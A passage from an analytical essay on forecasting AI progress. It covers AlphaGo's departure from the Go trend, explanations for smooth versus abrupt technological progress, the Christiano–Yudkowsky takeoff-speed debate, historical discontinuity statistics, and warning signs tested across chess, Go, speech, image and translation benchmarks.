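Thompson and colleagues' regression, which found a gain of 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power, also allows a rough adjustment for hardware. If one graphics processor does as much arithmetic as 100 ordinary processors, AlphaGo had about 590 times Crazy Stone's computing power in the match against Fan, which would account for 680 points. If it does as much as 1,000, AlphaGo had about 5,500 times the computing power, which would account for 920 points. That leaves 290 to 530 points for better software,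 which is close to the regression's typical error of 396, so by this calculation AlphaGo was not clearly off the trend.

Adjusting for hardware also lowers the earlier trend. The computing power behind Go programs has doubled about every year since 1990, which by the same regression accounts for 74 points a year. If so, only ten of the average 84 points a year came from anything else, and a remainder of 290 points would equal 29 years of software progress. The ten-point figure is far too uncertain to use, because it is a small difference between two averages from different periods. But a forecaster who attributes much of AlphaGo's lead to hardware has to attribute much of the earlier progress to it too.

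Estimates of how much hardware adds to playing strength also disagree. DeepMind's larger configurations gained 180 points per tenfold increase in hardware, and its smaller ones gained several times as many. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), which describes an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, reported that doubling the search still added about 200 points, or about 660 per tenfold increase. Running Crazy Stone or Zen on AlphaGo's cluster would have helped to separate the effects of hardware and software, as Brundage suggested, but there is no record that anyone did so. The effect of research effort is even harder to estimate. No earlier Go project had a team this large, so there is no earlier data for working out how much 15 more researchers should have added.

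The record therefore suggests that AlphaGo was two to five years ahead of the programs of 2015, before any adjustment. It isn't enough to determine how much of that lead would remain at equal hardware and effort.

### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 DeepMind made a second advance at least as large as the first. The ratings below come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, in which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues named the earlier versions of AlphaGo after their opponents.

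| Version | Main result | Hardware used to play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat leading professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Master also beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in May 2017. Okun, who reported from that match, writes that Silver said DeepMind had trained this version on games played by earlier versions of AlphaGo because no better games existed. Master had still started from human games, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and was given only the rules.

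Zero has one network, which gives both a probability p(a) for each move and a prediction v of the result. For each move in a training game, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations. The share of simulations that go through each move gives a new set of probabilities, π(a), which is usually better than the network's first guess. After the game, the software knows the actual result z, which is +1 or −1. It then adjusts the network to reduce

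(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term shrinks as the network gets better at predicting the winner, and the second as its guesses move closer to the outcome of the search. If the network gives a good move 10 per cent and the search gives it 60, training pushes the network towards 60. The next search then starts from a better guess and can find something better again.

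Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training and beat it 100–0 after three days. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days to produce the version in the table. When that network chose moves without search, its rating was 3,055, almost as high as that of AlphaGo Fan, which used 176 graphics processors.

Brundage had wondered how much AlphaGo depended on its collection of human games. DeepMind trained a network of the same design as the self-taught AlphaGo Zero on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than Zero did, but Zero was beating it within a day of training. Human games were therefore not necessary for this level of play, at least for a developer with enough computing power to replace them.

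AlphaGo Zero's rating is 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee's, which would be 17 years of progress at the historical rate of 84 points a year. A gap at this level is hard to interpret because the ratings come from games between programs, mostly versions of AlphaGo. Thompson and colleagues rate the leading human, Shin Jinseo, at about 3,800. Zero's lead of more than 1,300 points over him can't be measured directly, since he should lose almost every game whether the true lead is 800 points or 1,400.

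Much of the gain came from better network design. DeepMind trained four networks on the same games played by Zero. Residual connections, which let signals skip layers and were borrowed from image recognition, added more than 600 points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

AlphaGo's ratings rose while the hardware it needed to play shrank. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, show the rated power of its chips falling from over 40,000 watts for the Fan version to about 10,000 for the Lee version and a small fraction of that for Master and Zero. An adjustment based on playing hardware, like the one above, would therefore attribute all of the second step to software.

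That would leave out the computing power used in training. In its first three days, Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, taking about 0.4 seconds a move. At 200 moves a game, one machine would have needed more than 12 years, so about 1,500 machines must have been playing at once. *On AI and Compute*, a post about an analysis by OpenAI, reports that the computing power used in the largest AI projects had doubled every three and a half months since 2012. Master and Zero stand out even among such projects. The trend line on a chart of record-setting systems fits much better without them.

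## Why progress is sometimes smooth and sometimes abrupt

DeepMind brought a new method, a much larger team and far more computing power to Go within about three years, so AlphaGo alone can't show which of these causes a break in the trend. The other four tasks, and technologies outside AI, provide more evidence. Four explanations each fit part of that evidence, and they differ on when a break should happen and what should follow it.

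### Many small advances

Progress can look smooth because it is the sum of many independent improvements, whose good and bad luck cancels out. Suppose researchers try n ideas in a year, and each has a probability p of working and adds g points if it does. The expected gain is npg and the variance is np(1 − p)g². Dividing the variance by the square of the expected gain gives the relative variance:

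(1 − p) / (np)

It shrinks in proportion to the number of ideas. In the table, each idea has an even chance of working.

| Ideas tried | Points if an idea works | Expected gain | Relative variance | Typical deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 1 | 50 points |
| 4 | 25 | 50 | 0.25 | 25 points |
| 100 | 1 | 50 | 0.01 | 5 points |

One large idea is enough to stop the gains from averaging out. If researchers try 50 one-point ideas and a single idea worth 50 points, the expected gain is still 50 points, but the typical deviation is again about 25. Smoothness therefore depends less on the number of improvements than on how much of the total gain comes from the largest one.

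How smooth progress looks also depends on the length of the record. At four ideas a year, the gain typically deviates from its expected value by 50 per cent over one year and 16 per cent over ten. Chess fits this pattern. Rybka made two large steps within a few years, but progress over sixty years follows a nearly straight line.

### Inputs that grow exponentially

A measure can also rise steadily because it depends on the logarithm of something that grows exponentially. If performance P depends on computing power C,

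P = a + b log₁₀ C

where b is the number of points that a tenfold increase in C adds. If C grows by a factor r every year, P rises by b log₁₀ r every year, which is a straight line. For chess, the regression by Thompson and colleagues gives b = 242 and r = 1.38, or 34 Elo points a year. That is close to the actual average of 37.6, though some of the gain came from better software.

The same formula predicts a jump if somebody suddenly spends much more on computing. A hundredfold increase in computing power would add 484 points, as much as 14 years of growth at the usual 38 per cent a year. Progress should then return to its old pace unless spending keeps growing faster than before.

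### Neglected problems

If few people have worked in a field, the first group to invest seriously in it may still find large, easy gains. Suppose performance rises with the logarithm of the total work done on a problem. If five person-years of work have already been done, fifteen researchers working for a year multiply the total by four. If 1,000 person-years have been done, the same fifteen researchers raise the total by 1.5 per cent and improve performance by about a ninetieth as much.

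If this explanation is right, jumps will be biggest where past spending was smallest, and progress will slow once the easy gains are gone. The steamship *Great Eastern* is an extreme case. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, because one engineer thought such a ship was worth building. It ran at a loss, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

### Methods that need a minimum scale

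Some methods are useless with little data or computing power but better than all others with a lot. The experiment by Koehn and Knowles showed that neural translation was one of them.

Progress doesn't have to jump when a new method overtakes an old one. If researchers keep testing both methods as the data grows, the best result comes from the old method until the two performance curves cross, and from the new one after that. The graph of best results bends at the crossing but doesn't jump. A jump appears when people start using the new method long after the crossing point, as Google Translate's users found in 2016.

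A new method can also improve without affecting a record because it falls short on a different measure. Early aeroplanes got faster every year, but they didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one had the range to fly the whole way. When two British airmen managed it in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, which AI Impacts counts as 351 years of progress.

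New methods usually start badly and then improve fast, according to *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022). The first steam-powered ship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, but about every six months for more than 15 years after the invention of the laser. Korzekwa hasn't systematically tested the four patterns in the post, and thinks there is a roughly 50 per cent chance that at least one is mostly wrong.

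| Explanation | When a break should happen | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Many small advances | Rarely, and mostly in narrow measures | The old rate |
| Exponential inputs | When spending suddenly rises | The old rate, unless spending keeps growing faster |
| Neglected problem | When the first large team arrives | A slowdown as easy gains run out |
| Minimum scale | When data or computing power passes the crossing point | A lasting faster rate |

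The prediction about what follows a break is the easiest of these to check. In 1987 a new material raised the record temperature for conducting electricity without resistance from 35 to 93 kelvin. AI Impacts estimates that the record rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before materials of this kind and by 5.7 kelvin a year after. Of the 38 trends in the survey, 15 had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. This supports the view that breaks come from new methods with more room to improve rather than from one-off purchases, although the count was made at a glance. Image classification followed the same pattern after 2012.

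### Christiano, Yudkowsky and Hanson

These explanations matter to a dispute about whether AI will transform the world over several years or almost at once. In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about it in a long online chat, starting from Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*.

Christiano argues that when many well-funded teams try to improve the same thing, they have already found the easy gains, so nobody can leap far ahead. Before anyone builds a very powerful system, somebody else will have built a slightly worse one and made money from it. He therefore expects AI models to become more useful with each doubling in size or year of research "in a pretty smooth way".

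He does expect jumps in things that nobody is trying to improve, and he explains the gap between chimpanzees and humans this way. Yudkowsky regards that gap as the most important example of a sudden gain in intelligence. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and the ability to build technology was a side effect, so it could change abruptly while fitness changed gradually. AI developers, by contrast, aim directly at usefulness.

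Yudkowsky replied that similar technology need not have similar effects. He argued that AlphaGo contained little that was new to AI but still broke the trend in Go. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas had handled a tenth as many transactions. He also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons is a fixed multiple of the one before, so nearly identical reactors can behave very differently. A multiple of 1.001 increases the number of neutrons about 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations, while a multiple of 0.999 reduces it by about the same factor.

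Yudkowsky's other objection was that money spent on a field often doesn't go to the part that turns out to matter. Companies were spending billions on software when AlphaGo appeared, but no other team as large as AlphaGo's, with a large company's computing power, was building a Go program. He accepted that AI might advance through many small improvements, as chipmaking does, but saw no reason to assume it.

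A few days later, Christiano, Yudkowsky and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra narrowed the disagreement to whether advanced AI will be more like a single innovation or a whole industry. Christiano argued that innovations start small and become important only as they grow into industries. He had estimated that DeepMind's later program was about five years ahead of trend, but raised this to about ten while working through the Go figures. He didn't think this weakened his case, because so little had been invested in Go before.

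That defence works only if people measure investment before the jump. Otherwise, anyone can call a field neglected after it produces a surprise. Yudkowsky's examples have the opposite weakness, because he picked famous breakthroughs. When Christiano asked which technologies besides nuclear weapons had such an abrupt impact, Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Christiano replied that the aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered.

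### What would count against each view

Christiano named several results that would count against his view. He would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than it cost, unless the example had been chosen because it succeeded. He would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year. His essay also predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

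Yudkowsky found it harder to name a test that could be settled before AI transformed the world. He said that economic growth of 10 per cent in a year, clearly caused by AI, would look more like Christiano's forecast than his own. When Christiano asked what a graph of chess ratings should look like, Yudkowsky guessed that the slope would rise a little with Deep Blue, level off, and jump with DeepMind's programs. In fact, Deep Blue fell below Moravec's line, and the long-run rate of improvement stayed about the same after the change to neural networks. Yudkowsky had said he held no strong opinion about chess, so this counts only slightly against him.

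They did agree on one event to forecast, with a deadline. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave 16 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold standard in July 2025, and Christiano accepted that the forecast had resolved against him. An observer who had trusted both forecasters equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one on such questions. If no AI had won, the odds would have favoured Christiano by only 1.1 to one.

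Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. But he warned that it would be little evidence about crowded fields, since investment in theorem proving had been low and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. Progress was also less abrupt than the medal suggests. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* notes that a model released before the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could already solve one of the medium-difficulty problems when given four attempts.

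The economist Robin Hanson had debated Yudkowsky on the same subject in 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, with each invention making others possible. He calls uneven innovation "lumpy" and argues that most progress comes in small lumps and that AI research is no lumpier than other research. One of his reasons is that citations are distributed about as unevenly among papers in one field as in another. Citations are only a rough measure of how much an advance improves performance.

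Yudkowsky thinks AlphaGo and later systems refuted Hanson's view. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* suggests that Hanson would disagree because he sees Go as a narrow technology, unlike a city or a country, which has to do many things well. This is another use of the averaging explanation. A jump in one task is evidence against Hanson's view only if such jumps are larger or more frequent in AI than elsewhere, or if one advance improves many unrelated tasks at once.

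### How common breaks are

AI Impacts looked for trends that might contain discontinuities, so its figures are a loose upper limit for technology in general. Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. Twelve trends (32 per cent) had a robust discontinuity of more than a century, and ten events caused all of these. On average, a trend had a 0.1 per cent chance of such a discontinuity in any year, or about 2 per cent over twenty years. These large discontinuities supplied 14 per cent of all the progress in an average trend.

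The kind of measure made a large difference.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Large ones per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Performance at a product's main purpose | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Elo ratings and error rates measure how well a program does its main job, so the third row is the best comparison for the five tasks. Six trends are too few to give a reliable rate, but the pattern agrees with Christiano's claim that the features people are mainly trying to improve progress more smoothly than side features.

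The ten largest events had various causes. Four involved speed across the Atlantic, where a telegraph cable, an aeroplane or a missile had to cover the whole distance before it could set any record. A ballistic missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to get across, so anyone following the improvement in rockets could have expected the first success to beat the record by a wide margin. The 1987 superconductor was a surprise, because physicists had thought that theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. Nuclear weapons combined newly discovered physics, a critical mass and a huge budget.

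Experts seldom agreed beforehand on what would work. Korzekwa reports that few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed, and that some Manhattan Project scientists thought the bomb would fail completely. But smaller advances had usually come first, often after long stagnation.

To get a less selected sample, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a list on Wikipedia and read up on each one. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 discontinuities big and guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust breaks. That makes four in 50, or 8 per cent, a quarter of AI Impacts' figure. AI Impacts had also examined seven of the technologies that Sempere thought plausibly had big breaks, and had confirmed three. Using that proportion instead of a third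 would put the share at about 10 per cent.

Among technologies that had a big break, leaving out printing, the break came on average 88 years after 1750 or after the technology began, whichever was later. Sempere took this as a chance of about 1 per cent a year for the one technology in ten that has a break. Multiplying that 1 per cent by one in ten gives 0.1 per cent a year for technologies in general, the same rate as AI Impacts found in trends that often go back many centuries. For AI, Sempere raised the figures to a 30 per cent chance of a large break and, if there is one, a 2 per cent chance of it coming in any given year, but he said he had no principled method for doing so.

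Some of Sempere's breaks are the first appearance of a technology, such as powered flight, and are a poor guide to progress on an established measure like the Elo rating of chess programs. A technology is also much more likely to have a break at some point in its history than at a particular level, such as human ability.

### How unevenly algorithms improve

Progress is smoother when less of it comes from the largest advances. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson traced 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for solving the same problem. About half had improved little or not at all since their invention, while 14 per cent had improved so much that they could be used in entirely new ways. For problems of moderate size, 30 to 43 per cent of the families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware. A smooth average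 across computing can therefore hide long plateaus and enormous gains on individual problems.

The gains in AI may be just as concentrated. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold reduction, due to better algorithms, in the computation needed to train a language model between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and found that these explained less than a tenfold saving. Including other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

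Most of the remainder came from replacing older networks, which read text one word at a time, with the transformer. The transformer's advantage grows with computation, so tests on small models miss most of it. When they included this change, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a saving of about 6,900-fold.

A single invention can produce a steady trend. Suppose a new design's advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power, and developers increase the computing power they use tenfold every two years. Measured efficiency then doubles every two years, even if nobody invents anything else.

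## Which features seen beforehand separated the smooth stretches from the jumps

The usual explanations for abrupt progress suggest five things a forecaster can check in advance: whether the leading method still improves with more computing power or data, whether a rival method has already outperformed it on a smaller or related task, whether a newcomer could easily outspend everyone already working on the problem, how often results are tested, and whether the measure is close to its floor or ceiling.

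The table below records these five features at twelve dates. A "break" means that within five years the best results were roughly three years or more ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts uses a ten-year threshold, which would leave almost no breaks to explain. A question mark means there is no good evidence from the time.

| Task and date | Leading method still gaining? | Rival had won elsewhere? | Easily outspent? | Tested often? | Near a limit? | Next five years |
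|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1985 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | On trend |
| Chess, 1995 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | On trend |
| Chess, 2007 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Break |
| Chess, early 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | On trend |
| Go, end of 2006 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Break |
| Go, end of 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Break |
| Speech, 2005 | Yes | No | No | No | No | Plateau |
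| Speech, 2010 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Break |
| Speech, 2017 | ? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Slower |
| Images, early 2012 | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Break |
| Images, end of 2015 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Slower |
| Translation, end of 2014 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Break |

Many of these entries are judgement calls. For instance, the 2008 chess break counts as one only because the Swedish list's new test machines and a new version of Rybka arrived at the same time.

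### Gains from more computing power or data

The leading method had stopped improving before one of the jumps, the rise of Monte Carlo tree search in Go, and this sign produced no false alarms. That success depends partly on hindsight, because the clearest statement that Go programs could not use faster processors between about 2000 and 2006 is on a computer-go.info page last updated in 2016.

At least four of the other five breaks came while the leading method was still improving with more resources. Speech recognition is the best documented case. In 2008, Gales and Young wrote in *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition* that almost all large-vocabulary recognisers used hidden Markov models. In 2009, Baker, Deng and colleagues observed in *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1* that this approach still dominated after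 more than thirty years, and that performance "consistently improves when more relevant data are available". Within two years, a neural network had cut errors on telephone speech by a third.

A method can keep improving and still be overtaken by one that improves faster, so a forecaster needs to know how much each improves with more resources. The same group of speech researchers came close to asking this in *Updated MINDS Report on Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 2* (2009), which noted that future computers would get faster mainly by running more processors in parallel, and that designers of speech software had mostly ignored this. Neural networks running on graphics chips would soon exploit such parallel hardware.

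### Wins on a smaller or related task

A rival method's earlier success elsewhere was the most useful of the five features. It preceded five of the six jumps but only two of the six other dates. Monte Carlo programs won on the small Go board before they did well on the full one. Deep networks recognised the sounds in sentences read aloud before they could transcribe telephone calls, and they recognised handwritten characters and traffic signs before they won the ImageNet contest.

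A second warning in image recognition came before the 2012 contest, when a team at Google reported that its neural network picked the right label from about 20,000 ImageNet categories 15.8 per cent of the time. Grace quotes the team as calling this a 70 per cent improvement on the previous best, which must therefore have been about 9 per cent. The task was harder than the contest's, though the low score made the result easy to dismiss.

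The 2008 jump in chess was the only one without such a warning. Rybka was a better program of the usual kind, so there was no rival method to watch.

How well this feature predicts jumps depends on what counts as a related task. If neural networks' success at backgammon was a warning for chess in 1995, then the success of Monte Carlo tree search on small Go boards in 2006 was arguably a warning for chess in 2007. The Go result would then count as a correct warning, even though the jump in chess had nothing to do with Monte Carlo methods.

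### Neural networks in chess before 2015

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon learned to play backgammon at grandmaster level by training a neural network on the results of its own games. Thrun's *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* describes a similar attempt in chess, a program called NeuroChess that used two networks. The first was trained on 120,000 expert games to predict the position after one more move by each side. The second learned to evaluate positions, using the first to work out which features of a position mattered.

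NeuroChess won 316 of 2,400 games against GNU Chess, a free program, when both searched two levels deep. When GNU Chess searched four levels and NeuroChess still searched two, NeuroChess won 11. NeuroChess also brought its queen out too early, within the first three moves. Grandmasters move the queen to the centre when it is safe there, but NeuroChess had learned from expert games simply that a queen in the centre is good.

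Giving both programs the same search depth hid NeuroChess's biggest problem, which was its speed. It took about a hundred times as long to evaluate a position as a program with a simple hand-written formula. If each extra level takes six times the computing power, a program that is a hundred times slower searches log 100 / log 6, or about 2.6, fewer levels. Belle gained 200 Elo points per level, so at that rate NeuroChess would lose about 500 points. Thrun recognised the problem and hoped that special chips would solve it.

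About ten years later, in *A Self-Learning Evolutionary Chess Program*, Fogel, Hays and colleagues made programs with three neural networks each compete for survival and produce slightly altered offspring. The best one was rated almost 400 points above the open-source programs they had started from. At 50 points a year, that is almost eight years of progress, but the team measured the gain from their own starting point, not from the best programs of the day.

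A forecaster can't ignore a gain just because it isn't a record. The 2011 result in telephone speech wasn't a record, but other research groups soon made large gains with the same method.

Neural networks eventually took over in chess. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Yu Nasu introduced NNUE, an "efficiently updatable" neural network, in 2018 to replace the evaluation function in shogi and chess programs. A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can reuse most of its previous calculation. This removed much of the speed penalty that had held NeuroChess back. Chess ratings still stayed close to the old trend, so the successes in Go and shogi foreshadowed a new method in chess but not a jump in ratings.

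### Syntax-based translation

Syntax-based translation programs, unlike phrase-based ones, used a sentence's grammatical structure, which should help with word order. Sennrich (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation*, gives BLEU scores for phrase-based, syntax-based and neural programs on the same English-to-German test. The 2015 neural score comes from the University of Montreal and the rest from Edinburgh.

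| Method | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| Syntax-based | 19.4 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 22.1 |
| Neural | – | – | 18.9 | 24.7 |

The neural programs went from last place to first in 2016, although the syntax-based programs had looked more promising at the end of 2015. The syntax-based programs had gained 1.3 points a year, compared with about 0.25 for the phrase-based ones, and had just overtaken them. Extending that trend gives 23.3 for 2016, but they reached only 22.1.

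A forecaster who looked beyond this chart to Montreal's strong result in the 2015 contest would have been less surprised. The syntax-based method was also a real improvement. In the 2016 contest, human judges placed Edinburgh's syntax-based program third for English to German, while its phrase-based program tied for thirteenth. When one method overtook the other, the best result rose a little faster for a year but did not jump.

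### Proposed breakthroughs in speech

Speech researchers spent much of the 2000s looking to replace their standard methods. In *Pushing the Envelope—Aside*, Morgan, Zhu and colleagues (2005) pointed out that recognisers had processed sound in essentially the same way for decades, and proposed moving beyond the single summary of frequencies that recognisers used for each short window of sound.

Baker, Deng and colleagues wrote two reports in 2009 to identify research that could lead to "major paradigm shifts". The second report covers models of how sounds change over a whole stretch of speech, and programs that compare new speech with stored examples. It also suggests using features that describe how the speaker's mouth produces each sound. The models and programs were attempts to fix a known flaw in hidden Markov models, which treat each window of sound as independent of its neighbours once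 the state is known. Researchers had been trying such fixes for about twelve years.

None of these ideas produced a jump before neural networks did. The diagnosis was partly right, since the network that succeeded in 2011 looked at several neighbouring windows at once. But a real flaw in the leading method shows only that there is something to improve, which is much weaker evidence of a coming jump than a rival method that already makes fewer errors.

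The report also listed promising machine learning techniques, such as conditional random fields and reinforcement learning, and said that new methods were getting impressive results on a wide variety of tasks. It did not list deep neural networks, although they first showed promise on speech sounds at about that time. Li Deng, who co-wrote the report, later co-wrote the 2012 overview of deep networks' success in speech. A forecaster in 2009 who took success on related tasks as a sign of a coming jump in speech recognition would therefore have been right, but could easily have picked the wrong method.

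### Room for a bigger spender

Newcomers could easily have outspent the existing developers before four of the six breaks, and before two of the other six dates. This feature seems to separate the breaks from the other dates fairly well, but only AlphaGo's break came from a big spender, while small teams developed Monte Carlo tree search and AlexNet.

Progress in chess stayed close to its trend when large companies entered the field with Deep Blue and AlphaZero. Progress in speech recognition and translation departed from its trends even though large companies were already investing in both.

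Computing power has also become so easy to rent that this feature is nearly always present. According to the computer-go.info page in early 2016, an individual could hire a thousand processors for two hours. A forecaster learns more from signs that someone with a large budget and a suitable method is starting work, such as the 2014 Go paper co-written by DeepMind researchers.

### Frequent tests and the limits of a measure

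Frequent testing did not distinguish smooth progress from breaks. Four of the nine dates with frequent tests came before a break, as did two of the three dates without them. Testing mainly affects how early people notice a change and how large it appears, as with telephone speech recognition after the official tests ended.

Closeness to a limit was a better predictor, though only two cases support it. Progress in image classification and speech recognition slowed after results neared a limit set by the test itself, through ambiguous labels in ImageNet and disagreements among transcribers in speech. None of the jumps began near a limit.

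Limits inferred from a flattening curve, such as Roger Moore's floor for errors in conversational speech, are much less reliable.

### Did a plateau predict anything?

Three plateaus in the five tasks ended in breaks: Go from about 2000 to 2006, speech recognition from the end of 2004 to 2011, and Go again from 2012 to 2015. Together they lasted about 16 years, which might suggest that a plateau is a sign of a coming break.

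Other plateaus did not end this way. The top rating on the Swedish chess list hardly moved for four years after 2008, then rose again at roughly the old rate. Grace's 2013 report gives two examples from language processing. Programs that analyse the grammar of a sentence were 90 per cent accurate in 1992 and 93.2 per cent in 2008, though the tests may not be comparable. Researchers had worked intensively for at least twenty years on programs that extract facts from news stories, and Ernest Davis described the programs' improvement as "extremely slow".

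Counting these three as 4, 16 and 20 years adds 40 plateau years with no break. In total there were three breaks in about 56 plateau years, or one every 19 years. That rate is probably too high, since the plateaus in Go and speech are well known partly because of the breaks that ended them. A plateau alone is therefore weak evidence about the next few years. Before each of the three breaks, a rival method had already won on a smaller or related task.

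Smooth progress in the past is also a limited guide to whether it will continue. Grace judged in December 2013 that Go had been improving by fairly consistent amounts on a scale of a few years, less than two years before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that among the technologies AI Impacts examined, all ten trends that sometimes looked linear and sometimes exponential had at least one discontinuity, while trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have one. This comparison is partly circular, since a discontinuity can itself change which shape seems to fit.

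### Twelve dates, but few independent cases

If wins on related tasks had nothing to do with breaks, assigning the six breaks at random among the twelve dates would still match or beat this feature's record 12 per cent of the time. With five independent features that had no predictive value and were each present as often as this one, the chance that at least one would do this well is nearly a half.

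The evidence is even weaker than this, because the breaks in speech, images, translation and Go after 2009 all came from training deep neural networks on graphics chips. They also shared researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton (speech and images) and Ilya Sutskever (images, translation and Go). If these four breaks count as one, there was a break in two of the four cases with an earlier win on a related task and in one of the five cases without such a win, which is a very weak basis for a general rule.

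The shared cause was still useful to a forecaster at the time. By the end of 2012, deep networks had won in both speech recognition and image classification. Someone who saw these wins as one development could have looked for other tasks with plenty of examples to learn from, which included translation and Go. The first two breaks were therefore good evidence about the next two, although the four together are poor evidence that wins on related tasks predict breaks in general. Even this narrower reasoning has limits, since deep networks reached chess a few years later and left its trend almost unchanged.

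Hindsight also affects which cases and features are available. People tend to forget the rivals that lost. A later version of the Edinburgh chart, in Sennrich's *NMT*, adds the 2017 scores but has no line for the syntax-based programs. Anyone who learned the history from that chart would not know there had been a false alarm. AI Impacts' collection has a similar bias because, as *A prior for technological discontinuities* explains, the researchers dropped the less promising candidates at each stage.

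### Predicting that a break is possible and predicting its date

Success on a related task gave little indication of when a jump would come, because the delay between the two varied widely. Programs succeeded at small-board Go about three years before they reached dan level on the full board. The first good results on speech sounds came two years before the result on telephone calls. For images, the delay was one year counting from the contests of 2011, but about twenty counting from the networks that read cheques. More than twenty years passed between the backgammon program TD-Gammon and the first neural chess program to beat the best conventional ones.

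The delay depends on what limits the rival. In Grace's example from transport, the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed ocean liners didn't average across the Atlantic until about 1909. If it could have made the crossing, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. To predict the date of the 1919 jump, a forecaster had to track the aeroplane's range rather than its speed.

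In translation, the obstacle in 2014 was vocabulary, and researchers overcame it within two years. The obstacle in chess, the computation needed to evaluate each position, took much longer to overcome.

Forecasters can estimate a date from the trend in the main measure and use the warning signs to help decide how much to trust it. For Go at the end of 2014, extrapolating the long-run trend gave parity with top professionals by about 2016, while extrapolating the slower progress since 2012 gave a later date. The success of neural networks at predicting moves was a reason to favour the earlier date.

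### Trends against expert intuition

Brundage's 2016 post on AlphaGo summarises earlier research that found that forecasts from explicit models do better than intuitive judgements, and that quantitative forecasts of technology generally do better than qualitative ones.

Forecasts of when programs would beat the best human players fit this pattern. Hiroshi Yamashita's extrapolation for Go was off by one year, as is a projection of chess ratings from the early 1980s to Bobby Fischer's level. Five dates that people gave without such a calculation, one for chess and four for Go, were off by about 1, 5, 8, 30 and 81 years, with a median of eight. However, this comparison is biased towards trend extrapolation, because the chess projection relies on hindsight and people may remember Yamashita's forecast because it came true. Intuitive forecasts were sometimes good too, such as the one behind John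 Tromp's successful bet on Go.

Extrapolation did badly when there was too little data, as with Léon Dostert's single demonstration of machine translation, or when the method changed, as with Moore's estimate of the speech needed for perfect transcription. Forecasters who had numbers to extrapolate from sometimes still disagreed, as the two teams of chess programmers did in 1990.

People are also poor at recognising discontinuities after the event. Grace reports that many of those people suggested to AI Impacts turned out not to be discontinuous, and that the researchers later found many where they weren't particularly looking. Penicillin produced no discontinuity in syphilis cases or deaths in the United States. Eli Whitney's famous cotton gin of 1793 probably produced a moderate one in the amount of cotton a person could clean in a day, but two obscure earlier gins seem to have produced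 much larger ones, though the records are unreliable.

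## Testing the warning signs on general-purpose models, 2020 to 2026

The warning signs were found by looking for patterns in five known histories, so they may not hold elsewhere. General-purpose language models offer a fairer test because their record since 2020 wasn't used to choose the signs. One model may write software, prove theorems and play unfamiliar games, so a single change in training can affect progress on many tasks at once.

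### Loss and scaling laws

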